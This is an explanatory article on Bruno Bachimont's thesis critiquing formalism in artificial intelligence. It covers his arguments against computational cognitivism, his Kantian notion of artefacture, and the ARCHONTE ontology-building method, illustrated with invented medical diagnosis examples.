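# Bruno Bachimont's thesis on material hermeneutics and artefacture in artificial intelligence

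## What is Bachimont's thesis, and what kind of AI did it address?

The French engineer and philosopher Bruno Bachimont defended his doctoral thesis in epistemology, *Herméneutique matérielle et Artéfacture* ("Material Hermeneutics and Artefacture"), at the École Polytechnique on 24 May 1996. The full title continues *des machines qui pensent aux machines qui donnent à penser*, "from machines that think to machines that give us something to think about", and the subtitle is *Critique du formalisme en intelligence artificielle*, "A critique of formalism in artificial intelligence". Bachimont wanted AI researchers to stop trying to build a machine that thinks and instead build machines whose workings people can interpret as expressing knowledge. He called this kind of AI artefacture. He based it on a theory of knowledge he called material hermeneutics, which concerns how the physical form of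 an inscription, such as ink on a page or a pattern in a computer's memory, affects what people can come to know by reading it.

According to Ferri's (2018) *L'herméneutique matérielle*, a retrospective review in the journal *Philosophique*, the thesis is 354 pages long and has eight chapters, counting the introduction and conclusion. Jean Petitot supervised it and sat on the jury of seven. The other members were Jean-Michel Salanskis, who like Petitot worked between mathematics and epistemology; the philosophers Frédéric Nef and Bernard Stiegler; François Rastier, a linguist who specialised in how texts come to have meaning; the AI researcher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia; and Jean-François Boisvieux, who ran the medical-computing department of the Paris public hospitals.

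Ferri calls this jury prestigious and treats its verdict as recognition of the thesis's scientific scope. Most of its members were people Bachimont already read or worked with. Three years earlier, Bachimont (1993), in *Nature, Culture et Artefacture*, had cited Petitot, Rastier and Ganascia, quoted a private comment from Salanskis, and listed a medical paper he had co-written with Boisvieux. The jury's make-up is therefore a fair guide to how many fields the argument crosses, but not to how sceptics in AI would have judged it.

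The thesis was never published, which Ferri regrets, but a reader can follow its argument through three other texts. Ferri's review describes the thesis directly, but it is only three pages long and was written by an admirer more than twenty years after the defence. Bachimont's 1993 article in *Intellectica* argues against treating programs as minds and outlines artefacture. *Arts et sciences du numérique* (Bachimont, 2004), his dissertation for the habilitation, the French qualification for supervising research, cites the thesis and, on Ferri's account, carries out the programme it opened. Bachimont may have revised some of his 1993 views by the time of the 1996 thesis, and may have reached some of the 2004 ideas only after the defence, so the year of each claim matters.

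The slogan about machines in the thesis's title is older than the thesis. Bachimont (1995) used it as the subtitle of *Artéfacture*, an article in the November issue of the anthropology journal *Techniques & Culture*, which was devoted to animal cultures and "tools that think". He had already contrasted the two kinds of machine at the end of his 1993 argument.

### Knowledge-based systems

Bachimont criticised the kind of AI in which people write knowledge down for the machine rather than train a model on data. Such a program, called a knowledge-based system, solves problems in a field of expertise by manipulating symbols meant to represent what experts in that field know. According to Ferri, the thesis's main field of application is medicine.

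A typical system of this sort has a base of facts, a base of rules, and an interpreter that applies the rules to the facts. Espinasse's lecture slides *Contrôle dans les systèmes experts* (2004) describe the interpreter as repeating a cycle with an evaluation phase and an execution phase. In a much simplified medical example, invented for illustration, the fact base holds two entries about a patient, chest pain and pain spreading to the left arm. One rule reads "if there is chest pain and it spreads to the left arm, suspect an infarction" (a heart attack). Another reads "if an infarction is suspected, order an electrocardiogram". In the evaluation phase, the interpreter picks out the rules whose conditions match the facts, at this point only the first. In the execution phase, it applies that rule and adds "infarction suspected" to the facts. In the next cycle, the second rule matches too,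 and the program recommends the test.

Programmers call this forward chaining. In backward chaining, the interpreter starts from a hypothesis, such as infarction, searches for rules that would establish it, and checks whether the facts those rules require are present.

With hundreds of rules, several will often match at once, and the order in which the interpreter applies them can determine whether it reaches a useful answer quickly, or at all. Specialists call this the problem of control, and Bachimont started with it. He took his first doctorate, in AI, at the University of Paris 6 in 1990 under Gérard Sabah, and published a book from it in 1992. The first part of the enlarged second edition, *Le contrôle dans les systèmes à base de connaissances* (1994), covers control in blackboard systems, where several bodies of expertise contribute to one problem by reading from and writing to a shared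 workspace. The second part sets the theory of mind then common in AI against continental philosophy, the tradition of Kant's German and French successors. Ferri sees in this book the outline of the research programme for which the thesis supplies the epistemological conclusion.

In 1993, Bachimont explained why one would write a doctor's knowledge as symbols by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge that a computer might have to handle. One is scientific knowledge, which consists of quantities related by mathematical laws that experiments can confirm or refute. A hospital laboratory relies on it to measure a patient's electrolyte balance, the concentration of salts in the blood. A program that encodes such laws as calculations is as well founded as the laws themselves, so if the equations describe the body well, the numbers it computes do too.

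A doctor who diagnoses a patient from clinical signs relies on what Bachimont called phenomenological knowledge. It is qualitative, expressed in ordinary language, and based on the doctor's interpretation of what they see rather than on laboratory measurement. For many practical problems, people have no other kind of knowledge. The proposal to treat a computer as a manipulator of symbols as well as numbers, which Bachimont took from the American AI pioneer Allen Newell, therefore raised great hopes. Researchers would write the doctor's descriptions as symbolic representations that preserved the qualitative structure of what they described. The program would then transform the representations for a given set of clinical signs until it reached one that corresponded to a diagnosis.

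On this basis Bachimont defined AI as the automatic processing of symbolic representations of phenomenological knowledge, and ordinary computing as the automatic processing of coded scientific knowledge. Experiments can confirm the equations behind an electrolyte calculation, but under this definition of AI it is not obvious what could similarly confirm that a string of symbols in a machine still represents what the doctor knew.

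Many researchers appealed to computational cognitivism, the view that knowing and thinking consist in running programs over symbols. If a doctor's knowledge is such a program, then a machine running the same program has the same knowledge. In 1993, Bachimont targeted the version developed by Newell and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn because most work in AI had borrowed its concepts and vocabulary. He left other theories aside, including that of his future supervisor, Petitot, who traced meaning to stable patterns that emerge from physical processes without a program. Bachimont added in his conclusion that he was not prejudging other approaches. He argued against a particular theory of what symbolic programs contain, so his argument does not prove that no machine could ever think.

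In 2004, Bachimont traced this ambition to the 1956 summer school at Dartmouth College where AI was founded, attended by Newell, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy. Researchers in that tradition, he wrote, treated intelligence as a natural phenomenon whose laws they could discover and then reproduce. He thought their approach had often been reductive and had pushed others towards systems that assist intellectual work. By then, in his view, the idea of the computer as a model of the mind was losing its force.

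Bachimont's own doubts came earlier, while he was working as an engineer in medical computing. The 1993 article gives his affiliation as a Paris unit of INSERM, the French national institute for medical research. Ferri writes that professional practice led Bachimont to question the very programme he had tried to carry out, and calls the thesis a proof delivered by practice. That is a strong phrase, since Ferri's review names no failed project and describes no experiment. Bachimont also kept building formal systems. His paper with Boisvieux and others, also dated 1993, was about structuring medical knowledge with conceptual graphs, which represent statements as networks of concepts and relations. He evidently still thought such networks were worth making, but had come to doubt that they contained a doctor's knowledge.

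### The two senses of formalism

This combination makes sense once the word "formalism" in the subtitle comes apart into two claims, as it does in Ferri's account.

One is a claim about knowledge. Ferri traces it to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met in Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s and whose doctrine is called logical empiricism. On this view, the knowledge a statement conveys corresponds to the formal relations that structure its content, whether the statement is in French or algebra. An engineer who writes those relations down correctly has therefore written down the knowledge. Ferri calls this a principle of modelling.

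The other is a claim about formal systems and comes from mathematics. The German mathematician David Hilbert wanted to recast proofs as the manipulation of signs under explicit rules, so that people could check a proof without knowing what the signs meant. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an abstract machine that could carry out such manipulations one step at a time. AI takes from their work what Ferri calls a principle of effectiveness, that formal systems can be run as calculations. His wording, that the formal is operational by its very essence, slightly overstates this, since Turing also proved that no machine can decide, for every formula of standard logic, whether it is provable. But a machine can always apply a given rule to a given string of signs, which is all a knowledge-based system needs.

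AI researchers combined the two principles. The first implies that the rules about chest pain contain part of what a cardiologist knows, and the second implies that a computer can apply those rules. A computer applying them therefore seems to be using the cardiologist's knowledge.

Bachimont rejected the principle of modelling but kept the principle of effectiveness because, in Ferri's summary, effectiveness is a property of formal systems, not a choice of method or a theory of knowledge that someone might reject. The infarction rules will run whatever anybody believes about them. A critic can accept this and still deny that the formal relations in the rules are the cardiologist's knowledge, in which case the conclusion about the computer no longer follows. Bachimont had made a similar complaint in 1993, writing that AI, when it presents itself as a science, applies formal methods unsuited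 to its object, knowledge.

Anyone who gives up the principle of modelling has to explain why people still learn things from using a program that does not contain the expert's knowledge. Ferri reports that Bachimont devoted the second part of the thesis, chapters 5 to 8, to why a computer artefact can produce new knowledge. Bachimont's answer depends on treating calculation as a new kind of material in which people can inscribe what they know.

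### Phenomenology and hermeneutics

Bachimont drew on two philosophical traditions for an alternative to the principle of modelling. One was phenomenology, founded by Edmund Husserl around 1900, which describes things as they appear to consciousness. Bachimont explained it in 1993 with the example of looking at a house. A viewer sees only one side at a time, and the view changes continually as they walk around, yet they are aware throughout of seeing the same house. Consciousness unites these partial views into a single house, which the viewer presumes to exist without ever seeing the whole of it.

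For Husserl, the house in this sense is the meaning of the perception, and a phenomenologist tries to describe how such meanings arise and relate to one another. Bachimont also took from him the claim that meanings can only be described, not derived from predictive laws like those of physics. The term "phenomenological knowledge" comes from this tradition. Bachimont held that diagnoses, like tables, exist for people who perceive and interpret the world but have no place in the theories of physics.

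Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation. It grew out of practical questions about how to read scripture, legal texts and the classics, and in the nineteenth century the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey made it a foundation for the study of human affairs. Dilthey held that natural scientists explain events through causal laws, while scholars of human affairs understand what actions and texts mean. For example, a physiologist can explain why someone's arm went up during a meeting by describing nerves and muscles, while the other people in the room understand that the person was voting.

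Bachimont applied the distinction between explanation and understanding to computers. The laws of computation completely explain how a program gets from one state to the next. He argued that saying the program "knows" the signs of an infarction belongs to understanding, because it describes how a person interprets what the program does. He accused the computational cognitivists of mistaking that interpretation for an objective scientific description of the machine.

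## Why did Bachimont deny that a program's symbols amount to thought?

Bachimont made his case in the 1993 article, three years before the thesis, starting from the difference between scientific and phenomenological knowledge. A laboratory can check a calculated electrolyte balance against the patient's blood, and a blood test may show that a patient had an infarction. But no test shows that a machine's string "infarction suspected" meant what a doctor means by those words.

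Bachimont borrowed a distinction from Descartes to make the worry precise. Someone who sees a chair can be sure of having an experience of a chair, which is the experience's objective content. Whether the chair is really there is a question about the experience's objective value. Physicists settle such questions by experiment. A doctor's clinical categories have no such backing from physics, yet doctors solve real problems with them. So Bachimont asked how formal expressions in a machine could be enough to solve a problem for which people need knowledge. The computational cognitivists had an answer, which he spent about a third of the article building up before he attacked it.

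### How a symbol could mean something to a machine

The ordinary view is that a computer's symbols mean something only to its users. The machine just changes voltages, and a cardiologist reads the result as "infarction". Newell instead proposed that meaning could be an operation. In his definition, which Bachimont repeats, an entity X represents an entity Y for a process P if what P does with X depends on Y.

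A function that doubles numbers returns 6 when given "1 + 2", just as it does for "3" or "5 − 2". The result depends on the expression's value, whichever characters someone typed, so for this function "1 + 2" stands for 3. The expression means nothing alone, because something has to carry out the addition, but programming languages such as Lisp, in which researchers wrote much of early AI, build that evaluator into the machine. Together, the expression and evaluator have a meaning that no outside observer supplied, which Bachimont called functional content.

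Newell called this kind of machine a physical symbol system. It is made of ordinary matter, but its codes designate things other than themselves. The kind of matter makes no difference, since a program keeps its functional contents whether it runs on silicon or gallium arsenide.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam's functionalism offered a way to get from symbols such as "1 + 2" to a doctor's beliefs. As Bachimont presents it, a brain state is a mental state because of its computational role in producing behaviour. A doctor's belief that a patient shows a sign of infarction is then defined by its role, which is to result from certain observations and lead to certain tests. If so, the content of the doctor's knowledge is functional, and a computer that gives some symbol the same role has the same knowledge. In *Physical symbol systems* (1980), Newell presented this step as a hypothesis,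 namely that symbols in his sense include the ones people use every day.

If knowledge is computational role, every program has some, but Pylyshyn, himself a cognitivist, observed that one cannot always say what that knowledge is. The doubling function might be calculating a dose for two patients or the price of two loaves, and nothing in its operation determines which. He therefore also required that someone be able to assign states of affairs in the world to the program's symbols, for instance by letting "infarction suspected" stand for a blocked artery in a particular patient. Bachimont called this denotational content. It comes from an observer, whereas functional content arises inside the machine.

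In *The Knowledge Level*, his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Newell (1981) built a theory around such ascriptions. Engineers already described a computer at several levels, from devices and circuits up to the symbols of a program. Newell added a level above these, at which the system is an agent with goals, possible actions and knowledge. Under the principle of rationality, the only law at this level, an agent selects an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that its behaviour follows from this principle.

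Newell denied that any data structure could be the knowledge itself, and he used chess to explain why. A good player can work out indefinitely many facts about a position, such as whether the queen can take the pawn, or could if the bishop moved, so no finite list can hold them all. The player instead has symbols and processes that can produce the facts as they become relevant.

Pylyshyn then asked how beliefs could make anything happen, since a symbol's relation to what it represents is not causal. For example, a suspected infarction that does not exist cannot make a program order an electrocardiogram, but a physical pattern in memory can, by matching the condition of a rule. Pylyshyn therefore required every account in terms of beliefs and goals to rest on a program, and every difference in meaning that could affect behaviour to appear in that program as a difference in the form of its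 symbols. Bachimont summed up the position as saying that one cannot understand such a system at the level of programs or explain it at the level of knowledge.

On this theory, when people understand a doctor as reasoning from signs to a diagnosis, they are seeing the manifestation of a program running in the doctor, much as a thermometer reading manifests the motion of molecules. A computer running the same program produces the same manifestation. Anyone who claims that the doctor knows medicine and the computer does not has to find a flaw in one of these steps.

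### Does the theory split the world in two?

Bachimont argued first that the theory contradicts itself. Its defenders are materialists who want to study the mind as natural scientists study everything else, yet they hold that meaning emerges only from symbols, never from physical matter as such. He thought they therefore needed two kinds of matter, which would make them dualists. One is physical matter, which obeys the laws of physics and is observed through measurement, and the other is symbolic matter, which obeys the laws of computation and is observed when someone interprets a system as having beliefs and goals.

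This inference is too quick, because engineers describe one chip in both volts and bits, where a bit is a high or a low voltage, without concluding that the chip contains bits in addition to its voltages. Newell held that each level is defined both in its own terms and in terms of the level below, and that the two definitions must agree. He did insist that levels are more than a point of view, but for the physical reason that most circuits have no program level, so a circuit that has one must have a special organisation. Bachimont's own exposition describes functionalism as a form of materialism in which there is no software without hardware. That leaves two vocabularies with different laws, which materialists accept in biology and many other fields.

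The charge of dualism is stronger against the knowledge level. One can locate the bits in the voltages and the program's symbols in the bits, but on Newell's account no physical structure can be identified as the knowledge. Newell also admitted that the knowledge level assumes "aboutness", the relation between a thought and what it is about, without explaining it. He left the explanation to the symbol level and the mechanisms beneath it. But the doubling function shows that functional content does little to determine what symbols refer to in the outside world. Bachimont could have dropped the word "dualism" and kept the narrower complaint that an observer supplies the denotation and the theorist then treats it as something discovered in the machine.

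A defender of machine thought could reply in two ways. One is to connect the machine to the world, so that an electrode on the patient's chest ties the symbol to the heart without relying on an observer's interpretation. The knowledge-based systems Bachimont had in mind mostly worked on descriptions that people typed in, so his objection applies better to them than to a robot. The other reply is that the observer in Newell's theory is also an agent, and can ascribe knowledge only because it has a symbol system of its own. If a doctor can interpret the program, a suitable program could interpret the doctor. Bachimont could reject this reply only if human interpretation was different in kind from computation.

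### Can meanings only be described?

His second objection was meant to supply that difference. Following Kant, Bachimont took a natural phenomenon to be something in space and time that mathematical laws relate to other such things. For a physicist, an electron is only the laws about electrons and the measurements that fit them. The cognitivists treated meanings the same way, as data with an underlying program. Bachimont drew on Husserl to argue that meanings are not data of this kind.

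For Husserl, the house that a viewer takes to be the same from every side is a meaning. Bachimont pointed out that many perceptions can share this meaning and that it is not a component of any of them. People therefore cannot detect it the way they detect an electron. They learn about it through what Husserl called eidetic variation, in which they imagine changing a thing's features and notice which ones it cannot lose. A house can lose its chimney and still be a house, but it becomes a ruin once it loses enough of its walls and roof.

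Bachimont thought this very close to the method of linguists such as Rastier, who define a word's sense by how it differs from words with related meanings. A cardiologist asked to define "infarction" might explain how it differs from angina, in which the heart is short of blood but the muscle survives, and what each means for the patient. Bachimont used the term "semiotic content" for the meaning such a description brings out.

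A description like this can be orderly and open to correction without predicting anything. Bachimont reports that Husserl, in *Ideas II*, separated laws of motivation, which describe how things make sense, from causal laws, which explain events. For example, a doctor's suspicion of an infarction motivates an electrocardiogram in that it makes sense of the decision to order one. Bachimont concluded that the cognitivists were committed to two incompatible statements, that mental states need a causal explanation as computations and that they need a non-causal account as meanings. The American philosopher Stephen Stich had avoided this conflict by dropping meanings from the theory of mind. Pylyshyn objected that people understand and use some systems best by treating them as rational agents, and Bachimont agreed. Bachimont kept both statements but gave them different roles. He based artefacture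 on this Kantian solution.

Newell had already granted some of this. He used a story by Frank Stockton in which a princess must signal her lover towards one of two doors, knowing that a tiger waits behind one and a rival she hates behind the other. Newell said that we could not work out which door she chose even from a complete account of her knowledge and goals. He concluded that knowledge-level descriptions often fail to predict behaviour and that researchers must then turn to the symbol level. Bachimont went further and concluded that prediction was never the function of such descriptions.

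In a footnote, Bachimont conceded that functional and denotational semantics both came after Husserl, so citing Husserl directly against them would be an anachronism. He maintained that Husserl's opposition to reducing lived meaning to mathematical meaning still applies to these newer theories. It may, but that depends on why Husserl opposed the reduction, and the article gives little explanation beyond his statements that exact sciences cannot take the place of pure description.

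Bachimont's supervisor, Petitot, later disputed those reasons. In *Naturalizing Phenomenology* (1999), he, Varela and colleagues proposed to bring Husserl's phenomenology into the natural sciences. Zahavi (2004) reports their argument in *Phenomenology and the project of naturalization*. Husserl held that lived experience has vague essences, unlike the exact ones of geometry, and that mathematics could not capture them. Petitot and his co-editors answered that Husserl had mistaken the limits of the mathematics of his time for permanent limits, and that newer models of how forms arise and change could describe these essences. If Husserl's argument depended on the state of mathematics, so does Bachimont's appeal to it.

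Zahavi thought the editors had missed Husserl's main reason. Scientists study objects in the world, including brains, and take for granted that there is a subject to whom a world appears. Husserl wanted to investigate what they take for granted. Better mathematics would not help, because whatever it described would be another object. *O antinaturalismo de Edmund Husserl e a impossibilidade de uma fenomenologia naturalizada* (2023) again defends Husserl against the naturalisers.

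Zahavi's reading better supports Bachimont's claim that science cannot replace the description of meaning, but it helps his case against AI less than one might expect. Zahavi also stresses that the subject who belongs to the natural world and the subject for whom there is a world are one subject, considered in two ways. A neurologist could in principle explain everything a doctor's brain does, and the doctor would still understand medicine. So the fact that the laws of computation completely explain a machine does not show that the machine understands nothing.

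The American philosopher Daniel Dennett could raise a stronger objection. As Bachimont summarises him, a system is cognitive if people predict and explain it better by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. This criterion applies equally to people and machines. Newell thought Dennett was describing the same systems as he was, but making the levels depend on the observer. Bachimont wrote that a knowledge-based system has knowledge exactly to the extent that its user takes its manipulations for knowledge. Dennett could accept that and add that whether the user has beliefs also depends on how others interpret the user.

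Bachimont mentioned Dennett's view but did not answer it. To answer it, he would have to say that a doctor understands a diagnosis whether or not anyone interprets the doctor. Phenomenologists do say this, because they start from experience as the person lives it. Readers who also start there will think Dennett has left out the main thing, while others will find that the 1993 article assumes the difference between people and machines that it needed to prove.

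### Neural networks and language models

In 1993 Bachimont declined to prejudge approaches other than symbolic programs, but in *L'IA, le brin d'herbe, la caresse et le regard* (Bachimont, 2020) he treated all AI as calculation. He began that paper with the new successes of neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules that an expert dictates. He defined a calculation as needing elements that a machine can tell apart without understanding them, rules for moving them, and a space to move them in. Chess pieces meet the definition, and so do the 0s and 1s in a computer's memory. *Calculus* is Latin for "pebble", and he described the machine as pushing meaningless pebbles about by meaningless rules. By this definition, a neural network calculates whether a programmer chose its numbers or training did.

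Bachimont distinguished calculation from meaning by the direction in which each proceeds. Calculation goes from the local to the global, starting with the pebbles and rules and ending with the result, while meaning goes from the global to the local, a principle he took from Rastier. A reader needs some grasp of the context to understand the text, and of the text to understand its parts. He found the same priority of the whole in a blade of grass, whose organs make sense through what they do for the plant, and in a caress, where nobody can touch without being touched. He called these enigmas and admitted that pointing to the interaction does not solve them. Even so, he called the intelligent machine impossible in principle, which goes well beyond his 1993 claim.

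The argument from direction has trouble with language models, as one can see from the mathematics of an early ancestor of theirs. Gastaldi (2026), in *Ce que les mathématiques peuvent apporter à la critique des LLMs*, a talk given in Paris in May, goes through word2vec, a system from 2013 that turns each word into a vector, or list of numbers. It also gives each context, such as a neighbouring word, a vector. If the vectors are long enough, training is at its best when the product of a word's vector *w* and a context's vector *c* is

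*w · c* = log [ #(*w,c*) × |*D*| / (#(*w*) × #(*c*)) ] − log *k*

Here #(*w,c*) is the number of times the word occurs in that context, #(*w*) and #(*c*) are the total counts for each, |*D*| is the number of word-context pairs in the text, and *k* is the number of random contexts used in training for each real one. Suppose a text has a million pairs. "Infarction" is the word in 100 of them, "chest" is the context in 1,000, and the two occur together in 20. They would be expected to occur together 0.1 times by chance, so the ratio is 200 and its natural logarithm is about 5.3. If *k* is 5, the product is about 3.7.

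The vector for "infarction" therefore depends on which words appear near it across the entire text. The character strings are there from the start, like Bachimont's pebbles, but the numbers that determine how the program treats a word come from the whole. Current language models also revise each word's numbers according to the surrounding passage. Bachimont could answer correctly that the machine still does all this one local step at a time, but this means that a process made of local steps can let the whole shape the part. Calculation and meaning can then no longer be distinguished by whether the parts determine the whole or the whole determines the parts.

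Gastaldi does not conclude that language models think. He says that, a priori, they have no bearing on cognition, but that they can still be models of language. He also separates formalism from naturalism, the treatment of meaning as a natural phenomenon. Bachimont had rejected the two together in 1993, arguing that the laws of meaning are descriptive and therefore not formal. If Gastaldi is right, researchers can study relations between meanings formally without attributing a mind to the machine. That would not settle how well the formalism explains meaning. Gastaldi quotes a 2014 passage in which Yoav Goldberg and Omer Levy, who worked out the mathematics of word2vec, ask why it represents words so well and answer that they don't really know.

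In 1993 Bachimont treated interpretation as something the user does, whereas Demichelis (2024), in *The Hermeneutic Turn of AI*, attributes a form of it to the machine. Users of ChatGPT write their requests in ordinary language, which the system has to interpret before it can respond, and Demichelis calls this "artificial interpretation". He still denies that the system understands anything. He holds that understanding involves a feeling, like that of a pupil who has been reciting a lesson and suddenly gets it, and that computers cannot feel. He offers no argument for this last claim.

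These arguments about meaning don't imply that programs will perform badly. Bachimont thought that calculation gets its power from its break with meaning, and he expected machines to replace people in a growing number of jobs that employers had already made mechanical. However, he described AI's achievements as isolated and sporadic tasks that required extensive technical means. That description is out of date. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in "The Mathocalypse" in October 2026 that AI systems were proving theorems that had long been open.

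A proof checker such as Lean tests each step of a formal proof by its form alone. If the proof passes, the theorem is proved, whether or not the system that found the proof understood anything. Bachimont's argument is compatible with this and any other success by a machine, so he could not have cited a machine's failures as evidence for it.

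## What is artefacture, and how would an AI engineer practise it?

In 1993, Bachimont thought AI faced a dilemma about what kind of discipline it was. If it was a science of the mind, it depended on computational cognitivism, which he believed contradicted itself. If it was only a branch of computing that built simulations for psychologists and linguists, it had no subject of its own. A payroll program and a diagnostic program both manipulate symbols by rules. The diagnostic program is interesting because doctors find medical knowledge in it, and Bachimont objected that describing it purely as computing leaves this out.

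He traced the dilemma to the assumption that knowledge is a natural phenomenon which a machine produces by manipulating symbols. Without that assumption, AI can keep knowledge as its subject, because engineers can study how people come to find knowledge in a program. Bachimont called this change a Copernican reversal. Engineers would judge mechanisms by the knowledge people could attribute to them, instead of trying to derive knowledge from the mechanisms. He defined artefacture as computing technology that has to respect the laws by which people attribute meaning. It stands between nature and culture, since a program runs by the laws of computation but has meaning only for the people who interpret it.

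### Calculations and purposes

Bachimont took the philosophical basis for this from Kant's *Critique of Judgement*. A constitutive principle determines what something is built from, whereas a regulative principle guides how people think about it. In Bachimont's summary, Kant held that mathematical laws of cause and effect are constitutive of nature, but that they give us only nature in general. To understand the particular nature around them, people must also think in terms of purposes. For example, a biologist studies a heart valve by asking what it is for, although the valve closes only because blood pushes on it.

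If the biologist treats the purpose as another law of nature, both that purpose and the pressure of the blood have to govern the valve. Kant called this kind of conflict between two apparently well-founded statements an antinomy. His solution was that only causes govern nature, though we think of it as if it had purposes.

Bachimont saw the cognitivists' two incompatible statements about mental states as an antinomy of this kind, with beliefs and goals as the purposes and computations as the causes. He resolved it as Kant had, by making calculation constitutive and meaning regulative. Engineers only know how to build calculations, and users can only understand meanings, so meanings should guide the design and use of a program without being part of its mechanism. An engineer repairing a diagnostic program would look for the fault in its rules and data, not in its beliefs. But the engineer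 would need a doctor's understanding of the case to know that there was a fault. According to Ferri, Bachimont kept a Kantian strategy in the 1996 thesis and used it to develop a philosophy of computing.

The analogy with Kant isn't perfect. On a biologist's account, nobody designed the heart valve, whereas engineers give programs purposes, so a diagnostic program is literally for diagnosis, not just described "as if" it were. This barely weakens Bachimont's position, because the purpose belongs to the engineers and the hospital, and he needed the "as if" mainly for the program's knowledge.

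### From clinical signs to a diagnosis

An engineer practising artefacture would make two models. The semiotic model describes the meanings that users rely on to solve their problem, and so specifies what the program must let them understand. The computational model approximates the semiotic model with calculations. Bachimont wrote that these calculations simulate people's knowledge without reproducing it.

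Suppose a hospital wants a program to help its emergency doctors with chest pain. (This invented example is much too simple for real use.) The engineer asks cardiologists how they tell an infarction from angina at the bedside. They explain that patients often describe both as a tightness in the chest, but angina typically comes on with effort and eases with rest, while the pain of an infarction continues. The engineer builds the semiotic model by writing down these similarities and differences in the cardiologists' own words.

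The engineer then has to turn it into calculations. "Carries on" is too vague for a rule, so the engineer chooses a cut-off of 20 minutes. If the pain is tight, has lasted more than 20 minutes and has not eased with rest, the program adds "infarction suspected" to its facts. The cut-off only approximates what cardiologists mean, since none of them believes that anything special happens in the heart at the twentieth minute.

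A patient arrives with a tight pain that has lasted 40 minutes despite rest. The rule matches, and the program displays "infarction suspected: tight pain, 40 minutes, not eased by rest". Inside the machine, this is a string that a rule produced from other strings. The doctor reads it as a reason for suspecting an infarction, and can judge whether it is a good one. They may accept it and order an electrocardiogram. Or they may notice that the pain gets sharper when the patient breathes in and eases when the patient leans forward, which suggests an inflammation of the sac around the heart. In that case the engineer adds the missing distinction to the semiotic model and changes the rules to match.

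Bachimont made this kind of reading the criterion of success, and described it as a modified Turing test. In Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. It did not matter to Bachimont whether the system was "idiotic or intelligent", as long as users could recognise in its operation the knowledge they use to solve their problem. He argued that engineers could not validate such a program the way physicists validate a theory, because its meanings are only regulative.

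To give people something to think about, in Bachimont's phrase, the program has to show enough of its working for someone to interpret. If it displayed only "infarction: yes", the doctor would have nothing to recognise. A doctor can still learn from a program whose every step they recognise, because the conclusion may surprise them, for instance if they had overlooked one of the signs.

### The ARCHONTE method

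By 2004, Bachimont had developed a more detailed procedure, ARCHONTE, for building ontologies, which in computer science specify the basic concepts a program uses to represent a field. In his example, the formula Pain(*x*) ∧ Redness(*x*), logic fixes the meaning of ∧ ("and") but not what "Pain" and "Redness" stand for. Engineers usually label such concepts with ordinary words, which readers interpret differently in different contexts, but a formal system needs each label to have the same meaning everywhere.

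The engineer starts with documents written by people in the field and uses software to find recurring expressions. For example, in texts from MENELAS, a project on medical language, the terms "akinesia" and "hypokinesia" (absent and reduced movement) both occurred with "apical" and "anterior". These shared contexts suggest that the terms are related, but a person has to decide what each one means.

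For that, Bachimont used Rastier's method of defining words by their differences. A scalpel and a *bistouri* both cut skin, but Bachimont reserved "scalpel" for dissecting the dead and "*bistouri*" for operating on the living. The engineer places each concept in a tree and states what it shares with its parent, how it differs from its parent, which property distinguishes it from its siblings, and what value it has for that property. Bachimont also gave the example of "deputy" (a member of the French National Assembly) and "mayor", which come under "political office". Both are elected offices, but they differ in level, which is national for a deputy and local for a mayor.

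The result is a differential ontology. It has to be a tree, because a concept with both "deputy" and "mayor" as parents would be an office that was national and therefore not local, and also local and therefore not national. Bachimont expressed this in modal logic, in which ◇ means "possibly". If *P* stands for being a political office, *N* for being national and *L* for being local, his scheme gives, for the general concept of a political office,

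*P* ∧ ◇*N* ∧ ◇*L* ∧ ¬◇(*N* ∧ *L*)

In words, it is a political office that can be national or local but not both. For "deputy", *P* and *N* are true and *L* is false. The notation deals with a problem Locke raised about general ideas, that a triangle in general would apparently have to be both acute and obtuse. A general concept can leave such properties unspecified, to be fixed in the definitions of its subtypes.

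To make a referential ontology, the engineer then associates each concept with a set of individuals. Although no office is both national and local, one person can hold two offices, so the sets of deputies and mayors may overlap, and the engineer can define "deputy-mayor" as the overlap. Bachimont regarded the term as a convenient label that adds no meaning, which is why it appears only at this step.

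Finally, the engineer writes the concepts in a language that a computer can use for inference, to produce a computational ontology. A description logic is one such language, and it allows automatic classification. If someone enters the same person as a deputy and as a mayor, the program can conclude that this person is a deputy-mayor. The differential ontology has the same role as the 1993 semiotic model, and the other two ontologies have the role of the computational model.

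In *Semantic Commitment for Designing Ontologies* (2002), Bachimont, Isaac and Troncy presented DOE, an editor that supports all three steps. They had noticed that a concept's difference from its parent is often the property that distinguishes the siblings plus the concept's own value for that property, so the editor can fill in part of each definition. They traced the guidelines to a 1995 workshop paper that Bachimont wrote with three colleagues, so the method was already taking shape before he defended the thesis.

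The largest ontology Bachimont reported in 2004, for MENELAS, covered X-ray imaging of the heart's arteries and had 1,832 concepts and 488 relations. Four others, on cycling, early childhood, water and mathematics, had between 91 and 301 concepts each. These figures show that people could apply the method in very different fields, but not that doctors or cyclists recognised their own knowledge in the result.

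The tree may also suit medicine poorly. Burgun and Bodenreider (2001) examined the principle of opposing siblings in the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical vocabularies, and argued that it constrains an ontology too much. Viral pneumonia, for example, is a lung disease by its location and an infection by its cause. An engineer using ARCHONTE would have to choose one as the parent and add the other at the referential step. Bachimont acknowledged that a strict tree often seems artificial, but replied that it fixes one point of view to remove ambiguity. That is reasonable for a program with a single task, but doctors often need both points of view on the same patient.

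### Is recognition enough?

A false rule would pass Bachimont's test if the engineer and the doctors shared the mistake. Suppose the chest-pain program also contained a rule that a patient without chest pain is not having an infarction. A doctor might find this natural, but some people, particularly those with diabetes, have infarctions with little or no pain.

Bachimont wrote in 1993 that we know we have modelled some knowledge correctly only if people can interpret the calculations as knowledge. If recognition is only a necessary condition, a program could meet it and still be wrong about medicine. But he also wrote that validation could only be a matter of understanding, which is too strong for diagnosis, because a hospital can check the program's results against later blood tests and find the patients the rule missed.

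The MENELAS researchers set a different standard in *Issues in the structuring and acquisition of an ontology for medical language*, where they wrote that the formal use of a representation must above all conform to its meaning in the field. An engineer can check this one inference at a time. If the ontology classes infarction as a heart disease, whatever the program concludes about all heart diseases must make sense for infarctions. Such checks would catch mistakes that a doctor reading a single plausible output would miss, but not a false belief that everyone in the field holds.

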